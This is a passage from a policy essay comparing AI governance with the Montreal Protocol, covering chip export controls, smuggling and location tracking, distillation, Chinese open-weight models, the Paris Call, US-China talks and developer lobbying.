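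American policy has also been inconsistent. The government stopped Nvidia from selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said sales had to resume so that China would restart shipments of materials that other countries' factories need. China thus had a concentrated supply of its own to bargain with. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Three million H200s would equal about 37 Horingers, and the Council on Foreign Relations warned that this many in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

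Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that American rules don't limit how much compute a Chinese customer can use through a cloud provider. Providers don't publish figures on this use, if they keep them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to require cloud companies to identify their customers, because it cannot otherwise tell how people are getting around the existing controls. This requirement would be easier to enforce than most in this field because so few companies own most of the chips.

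### Chip smuggling and proposals to track chips

Chip smugglers, like CFC smugglers, rely on third countries and false papers, and estimates of the amount smuggled are similarly rough. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those chips were as powerful as an H100, smugglers supplied more compute in one year than Huawei has installed at Horinger.

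Prosecutors have found only some of the smuggled chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 4 percent of the median estimate of the number smuggled. Smuggling affects the overall balance less than these numbers suggest, because the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But a single developer with 50,000 smuggled chips could train a very capable model.

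The idea of tracking chips is older than most of these cases. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because large data centers are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips more easily than ideas, officials can count chips, and few companies make them. The paper proposed an international registry of advanced chips and discussed building controls into the hardware. It also warned that such powers could invade privacy and entrench whoever held them, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

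One later proposal would have each chip confirm roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip sold to a customer in Singapore answers a server there within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since a congested network could have caused it.

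In May 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to require location checks on chips. Nvidia objected to a built-in "kill switch", which it said hackers could exploit, but later developed location software that customers could choose to install. Voluntary tracking is unlikely to catch smugglers, because they would not install the software. Chips already sold without location tracking are another gap, comparable to the bank of CFCs in old equipment and insulating foam, though chips become obsolete much sooner than foam.

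### Cheaper training and copied answers

Developers can train better models without more chips because algorithms keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, far below California's threshold.

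A well-known example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its training, a third of the European threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4, an older and weaker model.

Developers can also copy abilities from a stronger model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 reasoning model, to train much smaller models that other companies had released. The smaller models became far better at mathematics, at a tiny fraction of the cost of developing R1. DeepSeek used answers from its own model, but the method also works with answers from another developer's model.

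In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed in a day. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long favored chip controls, so it had an interest in the accusation being believed. In a joint report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had harvested the outputs of American models in this way.

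Distillation is an imperfect way to catch up. A developer needs a good model of its own to learn from another model's answers, and the copy usually trails the original. But distillation still prevents the developer that pays for the most expensive training run from keeping all of the resulting capabilities to itself, even if it does not release the model's parameters.

### Open-weight models from China

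Many Chinese developers release their models' parameters for anyone to download. The House report found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one.

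This leaves a regulator with very little evidence to trace. Customs officers could compare records of CFC shipments, and prosecutors traced Innospec's bribes through its contracts. A downloaded model may involve no shipment, payment or contract. A company can also rename it and build it into another product, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. The House chairmen compare the situation to the removal of Huawei's telephone equipment from American networks. That removal required a $5 billion program, but radios on towers are easier to find than a renamed model inside another product.

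The chairmen's more alarming evidence is about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist, could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer also reported that anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Some caution is reasonable, because the comparison comes from a competitor and the chairmen are arguing for restrictions. But the government's standards institute, NIST, also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

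China may stop giving away its best models. The House report says some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such a change would leave fewer sources of new models, but copies already downloaded would remain available.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips, but less than they did. Training a model requires more chips working closely together than running a finished one. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. In December 2026, the news site TechNode reported that DeepSeek had said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

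Developers have also begun training models on Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, export controls no longer prevent Chinese companies from training large models, though they still limit how many such models China can train and how many people can use them at once.

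The controls gave Huawei a protected market at home and gave Chinese developers a reason to write software for its chips, which is the usual drawback of restricting a concentrated supply. Without the controls, China would probably have more compute today and a weaker chip industry. Which of those matters more depends on how soon one expects the most dangerous models to arrive.

### The Paris Call and the US-China talks

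On November 9, 2026, governments and developers agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from a day after the meeting, gives six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Of the five developers with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Together they had 48 percent of the five developers' compute.

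The companies promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down models within their control. The shutdown promise doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger that people will remove safeguards from such models but doesn't require anyone to stop releasing them. It also sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. Like the early climate deals among large emitters, it requires little that would burden its signers, but unlike those deals, it didn't include the largest states.

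The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been holding their own talks. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that agreement appeared in none of the written statements.

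A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers, whereas those two countries cause only 41 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. Each could also enforce it on a handful of companies at home without asking households to pay. But both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither saw CFC spray cans that way. Needing only two states to agree may therefore not make a deal likely.

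### Developers' lobbying over American bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because a rule for only the largest models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed the milder law now in force, which Anthropic had endorsed.

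The companies have since fought mainly over whether states may regulate at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block those laws for years. In August investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light, national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

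Anthropic has also tried to shape the contents of a national law. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a confidential bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

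Olson's theory explains why so few companies can afford campaigns on this scale, but not why they disagree. In the HFC industry, companies with patents on the replacement supported limits and those without did not, but AI developers all sell much the same thing. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to hold back competitors, which is Stigler's argument. Anthropic says it is worried about the risks. Both could be true, but a rule that applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue would do little to exclude small rivals.

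### How long the few can be regulated

People who want to regulate the leading developers now often concede that the chance is temporary. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out the reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. But the developers with the most compute also benefit, so they usually reach each new ability first. Dangerous abilities therefore appear at a few developers before they spread, and in the meantime governments can require those developers to test for them and warn others.

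Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that limiting access can work for long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the cost of building a capable model will keep falling, so restricting AI to a few organizations would require ever more intrusive enforcement. Society would also depend on those organizations never failing. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning protection at the places where an attacker does harm. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that the same message went to a million strangers. They also favor reporting duties for developers, so the two sides disagree less about reporting than about licenses or limits on open models.

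The hacking example supports parts of both arguments. At first only Anthropic had the ability, and it used that time to give Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could repair their software. If the report on Zhipu's model is right, that period lasted about five months. CFC makers had more than eight years between the Montreal agreement and the end of production in rich countries. Five months is too short to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty, so rules would have to be in place before the next dangerous ability appears. It is also too short for most organizations to repair all their software, which is a problem for those who rely on resilience.

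Five months may not be typical, because hacking ability depends heavily on programming skill, which many developers are pursuing at once for commercial reasons. An ability that required rare data or much more compute could stay with a few developers for longer. Many of the top developers' advantages also come from running thousands of copies of a model, which still takes many chips.

### The Montreal comparison

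Several writers have used the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body to develop advanced AI while national moratoria stop everyone else from doing so, and cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and money for poorer countries, but notes that AI develops faster and involves more varied actors. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by Tom Dlal, one view was that CFCs were an exceptionally easy problem and a misleading guide to harder ones. The reply was that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of frontier developers in one country.

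That reply is right about the number of producers, at least at the top of the field, but AI developers are in a quite different position from CFC producers. CFCs made up 0.5 percent of Hoechst's sales, while AI models are nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive a strict limit more easily, yet neither signed the Paris Call, so having another business does not guarantee cooperation.

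Unlike DuPont, the developers also have no safer substitute to sell. A developer told to stop at a given level of ability could sell only its existing models, which competitors can soon match. Companies would therefore give up far more under the consortium proposal than they did under the Montreal Protocol. A rule that lets developers keep selling but requires expensive testing is closer to what the CFC makers accepted, because developers would pass the testing costs on to customers, and large developers could afford them more easily than small ones.

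The other major difference is that AI models can be copied. A CFC maker needed a plant and had to buy raw materials for every tonne it produced. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under two hours. Governments could restrict trade in chips, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, because chips pass through ports, but they could not restrict trade in models this way.

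Compliance by most sources also achieves less for AI than for CFCs. If the producers of 95 percent of CFCs obeyed the treaty, roughly 95 percent of the damage from new production would stop, and the illegal CFC-11 production of the 2010s delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. But if 19 of 20 AI developers withhold models that help people make weapons and the twentieth publishes one, anyone can get it. Partial control would still somewhat reduce harms that grow with use, such as fraud or job losses.

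The comparison with CFCs fits chips better than any other part of the AI industry. Chips resemble carbon tetrachloride, the raw material that China began to monitor after it failed to find the workshops making CFC-11. A government that cannot find every AI developer can still monitor the few factories that supply them all with chips. But a chip is not used up as carbon tetrachloride is, so it can train models for years, and nobody can tell from the outside what it is calculating.
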